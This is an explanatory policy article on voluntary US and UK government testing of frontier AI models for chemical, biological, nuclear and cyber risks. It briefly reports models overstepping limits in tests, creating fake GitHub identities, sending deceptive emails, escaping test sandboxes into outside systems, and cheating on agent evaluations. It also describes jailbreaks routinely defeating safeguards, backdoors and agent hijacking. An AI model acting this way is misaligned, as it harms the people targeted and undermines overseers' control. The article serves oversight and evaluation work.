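# Voluntary Government Testing of AI Models for CBRN and Cyberattack Risks

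## What is voluntary national-security testing of AI models?

In voluntary national-security testing, the developer of an AI model lets a government body examine it, often before release, for abilities that could help someone build a weapon or break into computers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) do most of this work. CAISI is a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Both bodies need a developer's consent to see a model before its release. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that had not yet been released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

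### Why governments worry

Developers train a general-purpose model on a wide range of text and computer code, not for a single job. The same model can tutor a student in chemistry, summarise papers on viruses and repair software. Some of the knowledge it draws on is also useful to attackers. Growing a virus for vaccine work requires some of the same knowledge as growing one to spread it, and an engineer fixing a software flaw must first find it, as must a criminal who wants to exploit it. In the past, a shortage of trained people kept the number of serious attempts down. The fear is that a model that explains things to anyone at any time will give people who intend harm but lack training much of the knowledge they need.

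It is reasonable to fear that an AI model could help an attacker, but the fear alone is not evidence that it would. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and much of the theory is already available in libraries and on the internet. The important measure is uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with a model than with other resources. Uplift can't be inferred just from how much biological information a model can provide, which is one reason governments want tests.

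Officials use the abbreviation CBRN for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chemical weapons use poisonous substances such as nerve agents. Biological weapons use organisms that cause disease or toxins that living things produce. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material to contaminate an area without a nuclear explosion. Nuclear weapons are bombs that release energy by splitting or fusing atoms. The four require very different materials and skills, and governments group them mainly because each can hurt a great many people at once.

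Breaking into computers is somewhat different because it needs no laboratory. A model that can write and run code can carry out parts of an attack itself, whereas it can only advise someone who is building a weapon. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* describes a worry among officials and operators of critical infrastructure that someone could use such a model to find and exploit weaknesses across the economy before defenders knew the threat existed.

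### What evaluators can ask

An evaluator may want to know what a model can do, whether its safeguards work, or how it behaves when acting on its own. These questions require different tests, although people often group them all under "safety".

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do at full effort and without restrictions. For example, testers might plant a flaw in a practice program and record whether the model finds it. Developers train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses scores zero whether or not it could do the task. For this reason, NIST reports, developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A high score on such a version shows what help the model could provide, but not whether an ordinary customer could get it.

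A safeguard evaluation tests whether a customer could get harmful help from a model. Safeguards are the measures meant to stop a model from giving such help, whether the developer trains them into the model or builds them around it, as with a filter that screens its answers. The testers leave these safeguards on and try to defeat them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has opened its systems to government "red-teamers", people who attack a system to find its weak points. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the CAISI and AISI teams with identifying specific vulnerabilities and pressing the company on where it needed more evidence. It also says that deeper access made the red-teamers more effective. This is the company's account of its own cooperation, so it may not be impartial.

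Tests of behaviour examine what a model does when it has tools and a goal and nobody is directing each step. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes an example from cybersecurity evaluations at UK AISI in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. UK AISI traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so they were not 19 separate incidents. It had also given the models internet access and switched off key cyber-safety filters, so the number is a poor guide to how often the public versions would act this way. The incident does show that evaluators testing a model's abilities can overlook questions about its behaviour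 until it misbehaves.

Developers also run their own behavioural tests. Before Meta released its Muse Spark model in April 2026, its scientists tested the model under simulated operational pressure using PropensityBench, a framework from a collaboration led by the University of Maryland. UMIACS's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New Multimodal AI Model* (2026) describes this work, which involved no government evaluator.

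### From promises to agreements

The present arrangements grew out of voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made to the Biden White House in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined them in September. According to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), the companies promised to have products tested internally and externally before release, and to share information about risks. "External" testing could mean testing by a government or by a contractor the company had hired.

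Governments then created bodies that could do the testing. Britain set up its institute after hosting the first global AI safety summit in 2023, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The British government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* traces to an executive order President Biden issued in 2023. In August 2024 the US institute announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. These agreements turned a general promise to test into arrangements between specific developers and a government tester.

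The Trump administration kept the institute but changed its name and purpose. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he said that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". Yet in the next sentence he promised that AI systems would remain secure to "our national security standards". A day later, Carvao (2025) reasonably called the language somewhat contradictory.

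Under the same statement, CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign adversaries' AI systems and represent American interests against foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome. The centre continued testing, as Axios noted, and published an evaluation of a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, although observers had expected it to shift from safety to speeding up AI.

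On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The agreements cover pre-deployment evaluations (tests of a model before its public release), assessment after release and joint research. They also allow testing in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can take part and give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes. A spokesperson told Axios that the older deals with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). CAISI's director at the time, Chris Fall, had recently replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who had reportedly lasted four days before the administration pushed him out.

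The latest name came out of a wider change of vocabulary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump told a gathering of technology leaders that the government would be "officially renaming" artificial intelligence "superintelligence" (IANS, *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) attributes the change to an executive order from that month. By mid-October, NASA was reworking its communications and digital systems to comply, according to Dinner's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (2026). Federal usage now applies "superintelligence" to AI in general, although the term usually means a machine far more capable than any human. Some experts in Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026) consider the new name more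 aspirational than accurate.

CAISI therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its stated duties hardly changed. The new mandate, on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists six duties. Four match the June 2025 text word for word except that "SI" replaces "AI", and the other two only drop a mention of one NIST laboratory.

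Other changes that autumn may matter more than the name. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that by 8 November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' version, *AP sources* (2026), adds that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, so the request raised doubts about the centre's independence.

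### Who has signed

Five developers have publicly announced testing agreements with CAISI. These agreements are separate from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which has a different set of signatories. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the Accord as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices.

| Developer | Testing agreement with CAISI | White House Accord |
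|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024, since renegotiated | Signed |
| Anthropic | August 2024, since renegotiated | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | Signed, as Google |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Not a signatory |
| xAI | May 2026 | Signed |
| Meta | None as of late June 2026; unclear since | Signed |
| Nvidia | Not in the May 2026 announcement | Signed |

In June 2026, Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed to federal review, and officials were pressing it by email to do so, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on New York Times reporting. A Meta spokesperson said the company was working through the details and hoped to sign soon, according to Herald Business.

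Two later events could be mistaken for Meta signing an agreement with CAISI. In August Meta attended a White House meeting on the framework for Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order that invites developers to give the government early access to models with advanced cyber abilities. Nolan reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework, but a mix of administration officials will run those reviews, and agreeing to take part is not a contract with CAISI. The Accord followed in September. Neither Meta nor the government appears to have announced a CAISI agreement since, and there is no public sign that any of the five signatories has withdrawn.

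Amazon made the 2023 commitments but is not named in CAISI's May 2026 announcement, and neither is Nvidia or any developer from outside the United States. CAISI has still assessed Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, run it and alter it. CAISI can therefore test it after release without the developer's permission, but not before.

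### What "voluntary" means

Testing is voluntary in the basic sense that a developer needs no government approval to release a model. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the June 2026 order forbids anyone to interpret its early-access window as a licensing or clearance requirement. When a reporter asked President Trump in September whether the industry needed guardrails, he spoke of "tremendous self-regulation" and said the Justice Department and the FBI were there to deal with wrongdoing.

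Developers also choose how to respond to test results. A memorandum of understanding ordinarily records what two parties intend to do and gives neither a way to compel the other. NIST describes its agreements as a way to share information and as "driving voluntary product improvements". If CAISI finds something alarming, it can tell the developer and the rest of the government, but the developer decides whether to repair the model, delay it or release it as it is. A drug company, by contrast, cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has approved it.

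But a company can be legally free to decline and still find it awkward to do so. Stanciuc calls the reviews voluntary "at least in name", and the emails to Meta explain the qualification. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, goes further, calling the framework under the June order a "de facto licensing regime". That seems too strong for the CAISI agreements, at least on the public record, because Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without one. Still, the pressure shows that a company may sign for reasons other than its own wish for outside scrutiny.

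A developer's consent is not always enough for testing to go ahead. The Trump administration had asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with UK AISI before release. It reversed that decision in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report carried by Reuters and The Straits Times. The request was not binding, but while it stood, a company that wanted early testing in Britain had to consider that this might displease its own government. Two days before the reversal was reported, the president's new AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models, but the administration has not required them to submit models for testing.

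## Which risks do the agreements cover?

CAISI's May 2026 announcement refers only to "national security-related capabilities and risks", without naming specific categories, and it does not include the text of the agreements. The announcement therefore leaves unclear whether CAISI may test a Google DeepMind model for its ability to help with nerve agents or dirty bombs. NIST does say in it that CAISI renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Both texts are public, and together they are the best evidence of what the agreements cover, although they differ slightly from each other.

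### What CAISI's mandate names

The secretary's directives are the duties Howard Lutnick announced in June 2025, which CAISI kept under its new name. One is to evaluate AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Which risks this duty covers depends on how one reads that phrase.

"Such as" makes the three risks examples, so CAISI could take up a fourth without anyone rewriting the mandate. "Demonstrable" narrows the range of risks. The mandate doesn't define the word, but it probably means that evaluators can show the risk with evidence, for instance by setting a model a task and watching it succeed. A danger that people infer from an argument about future machines would not qualify. "Cybersecurity" could mean a model's skill at breaking into computers, or how easily somebody could break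 into the model. It presumably means the first, since the sentence concerns what models are capable of.

The mandate also limits CAISI to leading unclassified evaluations. The May 2026 agreements allow testing in classified settings too, which suggests that CAISI can join classified tests that another agency leads.

CAISI has a separate duty to check adversaries' AI systems for security vulnerabilities, "malign foreign influence" and backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a model and triggered by a particular input. For example, a coding assistant with a backdoor might write sound programs for everyone except one chosen customer. CAISI's mandate does not include looking for backdoors in models from OpenAI or xAI, though a dishonest employee or an intruder could plant one there too.

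In Lutnick's announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce promised to identify "vulnerabilities and threats within systems developed in the U.S. and abroad", which goes further than the duties listed beneath it. For American systems, the closest listed duty is to develop guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving security. CAISI could do all of that without examining any particular company's model.

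### The longer list in the AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan seven weeks after Lutnick's announcement. The national security passage, in AGORA's unofficial copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), covers cyberattacks, "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or explosives (CBRNE) weapons", and "novel security vulnerabilities". The mandate does not name radiological, nuclear or explosives risks. Under the plan, CAISI is to lead the evaluations in partnership with developers and with agencies that have expertise in CBRNE weapons.

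The plan also gives a reason for testing that has little to do with product safety. Because the United States leads in AI, the risks in American models probably preview what foreign adversaries will soon have. On this view, testing an American model is partly intelligence work. This reasoning also helps explain why CAISI has to compare American and foreign systems and track how widely people adopt the foreign ones. Elsewhere, the plan assigns CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points, which is unrelated to weapons.

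If the agreements reflect both documents, CAISI probably focuses its own work mainly on cyber, biological and chemical risks and relies on other agencies' expertise for the rest. An earlier division of labour in Washington was roughly the same.

### Who holds nuclear and radiological risks

In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum, known as NSM-25, that divided the testing of AI models among several agencies. According to the text held by the American Presidency Project, the Commerce Department was to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of models before release, through the institute that later became CAISI. The tests were to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy". The memorandum explicitly excluded nuclear risk from these tests and assigned that testing to the Department of Energy.

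Within the Department of Energy, the work went mainly to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* describes the assignment as leading the evaluation of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk on behalf of the whole government.

Secrecy is a practical reason to keep this work away from a standards agency. To judge whether a model's advice about a nuclear weapon is correct, a tester must know the correct answer, and much of that knowledge is secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives it a special legal category, "restricted data". The memorandum therefore told the Department of Energy to build facilities that could run both classified and unclassified tests and could use restricted data.

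The National Security Agency, which collects foreign communications and protects government networks, was also to develop classified tests of how far a model could speed up cyberattacks. Plans for classified chemical and biological tests were less advanced. The memorandum asked for a roadmap and a pilot project at the Department of Energy.

President Trump signed a new memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026, according to Fudan University (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) confirms that it rescinds and replaces Biden's 2024 memorandum, which therefore no longer provides authority for the NNSA's role. But the reasons for that role still apply. The NNSA still has the weapons scientists, the law still restricts the data, and CAISI's mandate still requires it to coordinate with the Department of Energy. The NNSA therefore remains the agency most likely to run nuclear and radiological tests,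 though this is an inference from who has the knowledge.

NSPM-11 mainly concerns the AI that the military and intelligence agencies will use. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* contrasts it with Biden's approach, which sent frontier models to NIST for voluntary testing. Under the new memorandum, testing moves in-house and assurance becomes a term of the contract. The system must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. These requirements make sense for a military buyer, but a model could meet all four and still help a member of the public make a poison. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed three days before the memorandum, covers models intended for the public, but only their cyber abilities.

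### What changed between 2024 and 2025

Biden's memorandum also required the institute to test whether models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and whether they could automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. Where appropriate, the tests were to address privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression. CAISI's June 2025 mandate includes none of these subjects and instead adds the duties concerning adversaries' systems.

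The removal of civil rights is easy to understand, since Lutnick had accused officials of using national security as cover for censorship. The removal of autonomy is harder to explain, because a model that attacks computers on its own initiative is a security problem regardless of the old institute's politics. The mandate gives no reason for it. Perhaps the drafters did not think the risk could be demonstrated in mid-2025, or perhaps they thought the words "such as" would cover it.

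### Britain's list

The British government published its own list of risks when it renamed UK AISI in February 2025. The list included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Neither the announcement nor CAISI's mandate includes nuclear or radiological weapons, and CAISI's mandate also leaves out ordinary crimes such as fraud.

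UK AISI's research agenda of May 2025 is much broader, also covering autonomous systems, the strength of safeguards, and methods for keeping control of a model that does not behave as intended. UK AISI has the money to cover more topics. CAISI receives $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget.

### What developers list for themselves

The companies that submit models for testing also list risks in their own safety frameworks. These typically set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The frameworks don't bind CAISI, but they show which risks each developer has publicly committed to monitor.

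Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest, took effect on 8 July 2026. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if it can do the work of one of the few specialists, perhaps hundreds in the world, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

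Another threshold covers misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. It applies when people rely heavily on such systems and give them enough access to sensitive assets that sabotage could plausibly make a later global catastrophe more likely. The remaining threshold covers AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Its examples include weapons development, so it could in principle cover nuclear weapons research, but for now Anthropic evaluates only research on AI itself.

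Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and none specifically for nuclear or radiological weapons. Earlier versions used the wider CBRN category. In March 2025, for example, the company added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state programmes with CBRN weapons (Anthropic, 2026). It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the thresholds now name only chemical and biological weapons.

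Anthropic's policy sets no level of hacking ability at which the company must strengthen its protections, though the company does pay attention to hacking. Anthropic explains in the policy that it wants to keep the document focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that other company policies address other concerns. In May 2026 MeriTalk reported that Anthropic had confirmed talks with American officials about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking capabilities.

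OpenAI made a similar cut in the April 2025 revision of its *Preparedness Framework*. The 2023 version had treated all CBRN threats as one category. The revision tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, moved nuclear and radiological risks to a lower tier for further research, and dropped persuasion. Google DeepMind kept CBRN as one category in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. That version also covered cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, added harmful manipulation, and expanded its treatment of models that might resist human control. Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic revised its own five times in the first seven months of 2026, so the lists at OpenAI and Google DeepMind may also have changed since these versions.

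The White House Accord of September 2026 is another list that companies have accepted. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors

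The Accord's internal controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, the same three risks as CAISI's mandate. The signatories also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, which the mandate does not mention. The Accord does not provide for government tests. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising the industry's self-regulation.

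### Coverage compared

The table compares the American texts with Anthropic's current policy. "Stated" means the text names the risk or plainly describes it. "Implied" means a broader phrase, or a duty to work with a particular agency, suggests that the text covers the risk.

| Risk | 2024 memorandum (rescinded) | CAISI's mandate | AI Action Plan | White House Accord | Anthropic's policy 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
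| Biological | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Chemical | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Radiological | Stated, for the NNSA | Implied | Stated | Absent | Absent |
| Nuclear | Stated, for the NNSA | Implied | Stated | Absent | Absent |
| Cyber | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Absent |
| Safeguards | Stated | Implied | Implied | Implied | Stated |
| Agent hijacking | Implied | Implied | Implied | Absent | Absent |
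| Backdoors | Implied | Stated, for adversaries' systems | Stated, for adversaries' systems | Absent | Implied |
| Loss of control | Stated, as system autonomy | Absent | Implied, as a research subject | Stated, as alignment and unintended hacking | Stated, as misaligned AI |

Some of the "implied" entries are weak. CAISI's mandate suggests nuclear and radiological risks only because it requires CAISI to coordinate with the Department of Energy, which also does many other things. The entry for agent hijacking, the takeover of an AI agent through instructions hidden in material it reads, is based on general language about the security of AI systems. The table records what the texts cover, not what testers do. Anthropic counts red-teaming and payments to outsiders who find flaws among its existing protections, but only against chemical and biological misuse.

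Nuclear and radiological weapons are the least covered of the weapons risks. Now that the 2024 memorandum is no longer in force, the Action Plan is the only current text in the table that names them. This may matter little for radiological weapons if the main obstacle to a dirty bomb is getting radioactive material, which an AI model cannot supply. Still, CAISI's mandate omits both kinds without explanation.

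### Should the list be narrow?

An advantage of the short list is that testers can measure the risks on it. They can give a model a hacking task and record whether it succeeds, but researchers have no equally settled test for whether a model would escape human control. A government body that reports only what it can show is also harder to accuse of being political, an accusation CAISI's predecessor had faced.

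The better argument is that a company can hire biologists but cannot give them restricted data or intelligence about what terrorist groups have attempted.

 

Government testers add most where they know things that companies don't. Much of the rest, companies can do for themselves.

The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* applies similar reasoning within biology. It warns against an approach that could draw attention to lower-consequence risks, and points out that frontier companies already run large and costly sets of biosecurity tests. It recommends that CAISI instead start from the outcomes it most wants to prevent, identify the capabilities that could lead to them, and only then build evaluations. This is good advice for a centre with $10 million a year. But it concerns which biological risks to test first, so it isn't a reason for CAISI to leave out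 non-biological risks.

A risk missing from the list may go untested. The word "demonstrable" makes this problem worse, because evaluators usually demonstrate a risk by testing for it. If CAISI waits for a demonstration before it builds a test, it may not test for a new kind of danger until that danger has appeared in the real world.

Autonomy is a difficult omission for defenders of the short list to justify. It was in the 2024 memorandum but is not in the 2025 mandate. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then entered outside systems without authorisation. Mascellino notes that OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents. These incidents make it difficult to maintain that the risk is too speculative to test, though they don't prove that CAISI would have caught the problem had autonomy stayed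 on its list.

CAISI's staff have worked on subjects beyond the three risks named as examples. The centre's research blog has covered models that cheat on agent evaluations, and Anthropic credits its testers with finding weaknesses in safeguards. But permission to test for other risks is weaker than a duty to do so, particularly at a small centre that has lost staff. Outsiders also have few ways to check what CAISI chooses to test. According to ABC News, Congress began asking in August 2026 why the centre's reports had stopped appearing.

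## How does a government test run, from access to report?

The fullest public accounts of government testing before a model's release are two reports from late 2024. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, wrote them with UK AISI. One covers an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and the other covers OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Newer models have long since overtaken both, so the scores are out of date, but the reports still show what the testers did and in what order.

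### The agreement

Most of the practical terms of CAISI's agreements with developers are unknown. NIST's May 2026 announcement gives no minimum period of access, amount of computing power or rule on whether CAISI may publish its findings. According to the announcement, the drafters left room to respond quickly to advances in AI, so the parties may settle such details model by model. The original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

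No statute fills these gaps. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) notes that CAISI still lacked permanent legal standing in May 2026. The 30-day window in the June 2026 executive order is part of a separate scheme.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises "expanded early access" to its models and their safeguards, technical staff to work alongside government evaluators, and "a significant compute allocation", meaning processing time for tests and research. It gives no figures for any of these. The promise of early access covers only models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and Anthropic doesn't explain who decides which models qualify.

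### Getting access

In 2024 the testers reached the models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Their software sent the model a task and a list of tools. It ran any command in the model's reply on a sealed-off virtual computer and sent back the result, repeating this until the model finished or ran out of steps. Testers can do all of this without a copy of the model.

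The length of the testers' access is unknown. The Claude report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and the o1 report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) both mention only "a limited period of access". Both warn that ordinary users, who have more time, will probably find ways to get better performance from the model than the testers did.

The depth of access matters as well as its length. UK AISI had already tested a near-final version of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the EA Forum, guessed that the institute had received only "maximally shallow access", since Anthropic would otherwise have mentioned deeper access. That inference from silence may be wrong, but the worry behind it is sound, because a tester who can only send prompts may fail to draw out an ability that users discover months later. The post contrasts Anthropic with Google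 DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

Testers had deeper access to OpenAI's systems by 2025, at least for one kind of test. Starting that May, UK AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 on a weekly cycle, using tools that the public does not have, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). An engagement can therefore last for months and cover more than one product, unlike a single inspection before launch.

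### Which version do the testers get?

A developer keeps changing a model until its release, saving copies called checkpoints along the way. It can also sell the same model with different safeguards, so a report that a government tested a model is incomplete unless it identifies the configuration tested. For example, Anthropic's June 2026 system card describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. Anthropic did the same with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September.

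Test results can differ greatly depending on which safeguards are active. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, under the standard safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that demonstrate a software flaw. It completed 92% under Daybreak Blue, a more permissive setting for vetted defenders. Someone who tested only the standard version might conclude that the model was almost useless for this work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the model's results on another exploit test and notes that they reflect Daybreak Blue access, not the default product.

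Refusals can also make a score hard to interpret. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical laboratory knowledge needed to create a biological threat. The model scored 63% if refusals counted as wrong and 90% if they counted as correct. Its real ability was presumably somewhere in between. OpenAI's expert baseline was 80%, so the treatment of refusals determined whether the model appeared to match the experts. Removing the safeguards avoids this problem, but NIST says only that developers "frequently" reduce or remove them for CAISI, which implies that they sometimes don't. UK AISI's 2026 cyber tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came with the usual caveat that the results did not necessarily reflect what ordinary users could access, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

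Testing an early checkpoint leaves a different uncertainty, because the developer may still improve the model. The version of o1 that the two institutes tested lacked the full set of safeguards planned for release and had faults in calling tools and formatting its answers. The testers changed their software to help the model recover from errors, but it still completed only 50% of UK AISI's software engineering tasks, against 67% for the best comparison model. The institutes cautioned that a version better suited to using tools might do better on many of the tests, and they made no claims about other versions of o1.

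Results for different versions of a model are hard to compare, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows. In November 2024, UK AISI reported that the pre-release version solved 36% of its "apprentice" level cyber tasks. In the o1 report a month later, the publicly released version solved 46% at that level. The testing software or the number of attempts may have changed along with the version. The December test also had only 13 tasks at that level, so a difference of ten percentage points is little more than one task.

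### Running the tests

The Claude test covered biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. The o1 test covered the first three. Each institute ran its own tests, but the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the testers asked the model questions with known answers, gave it practical tasks on a virtual computer, had scientific experts examine it as it worked, and used prompts to try to bypass its safeguards.

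The staff first tried preliminary versions of the tests on a separate "development set" of tasks. They read the results by hand, looking for problems that could make a capable model fail, such as a badly worded instruction or a missing program. After correcting the prompts and the virtual computers, they ran the full set. Using separate tasks for these corrections matters because adjusting the methods on the real test can inflate the score. For o1, some problems remained after the full run, so the staff returned to the development set, reduced the faults and ran everything again.

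The testers also had to decide how much work to allow the model on each task. CAISI gave o1 ten attempts at each cyber task, with at most 100 messages per attempt. In both reports, the institutes spent much less than a person would have cost for the same work, and they acknowledged that this might understate what the models could do. UK AISI later found that raising the limit on computing power changes both the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve. The amount of compute in an agreement therefore affects the result, and it is one of the terms that remain unpublished.

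The findings were mostly not alarming by the standards of the time. Claude scored well below human experts in most of CAISI's biology tests, although it sometimes beat them when it had specialist software. On tasks that involved improving another AI model, it averaged 57% on a scale where 100% was the best improvement by humans, compared with 48% for the best comparison model. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* found that o1 performed about as well as the comparison models, except that it solved three cryptography challenges no other model had.

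Claude's safeguards did worse. CAISI tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request so that a model answers when it should refuse, and most of them worked. UK AISI added its own jailbreaks and found that testers could "routinely" get past the safeguards. Both institutes said this was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. They tested only the safeguards built into the model, and a company may have further protections around it.

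### Help from other agencies

Four other parts of the US government helped CAISI with the o1 test. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the models' attempts at cyber tasks. They gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the tasks were, and on how the models' strengths and weaknesses might carry over to real operations. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

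An automatic score shows whether a model solved a puzzle, but someone who has defended real networks can judge whether the puzzle resembles anything an attacker would do. The TRAINS Taskforce, CAISI's interagency group, might now contribute that kind of judgment. NIST's 2026 announcement doesn't identify which agencies take part in any particular test, or explain what happens when they disagree with CAISI.

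NIST does not say where the model runs or who operates it in classified tests. The 2024 arrangements would probably not work, because if the model ran on its developer's computers, a secret question about a weapon would leave the government's control. A classified test probably needs either a copy of the model on approved government machines or a secure facility run by staff with security clearances. The results may be secret too, in which case the developer could learn that its model had a problem but not exactly what the testers had asked.

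### Feedback and publication

Anthropic and OpenAI both received the institutes' initial findings before releasing their models, but the public saw the reports only afterward. CAISI and UK AISI published the Claude report on 19 November, four weeks after the model came out, and NIST published its summary of the o1 test 13 days after that model's release. Outsiders could therefore use the reports to understand a launch, but not to object to it beforehand.

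Both reports were also incomplete. UK AISI withheld its biology findings each time, so the published biology results are CAISI's alone. The institutes warned readers not to take the results as a sign that either model was safe or appropriate to release. The o1 report also contains at least one error. Its opening summary gives o1's score on the apprentice-level cyber tasks as 46%, which would tie the best comparison model, but the results section and NIST's summary both give 36%.

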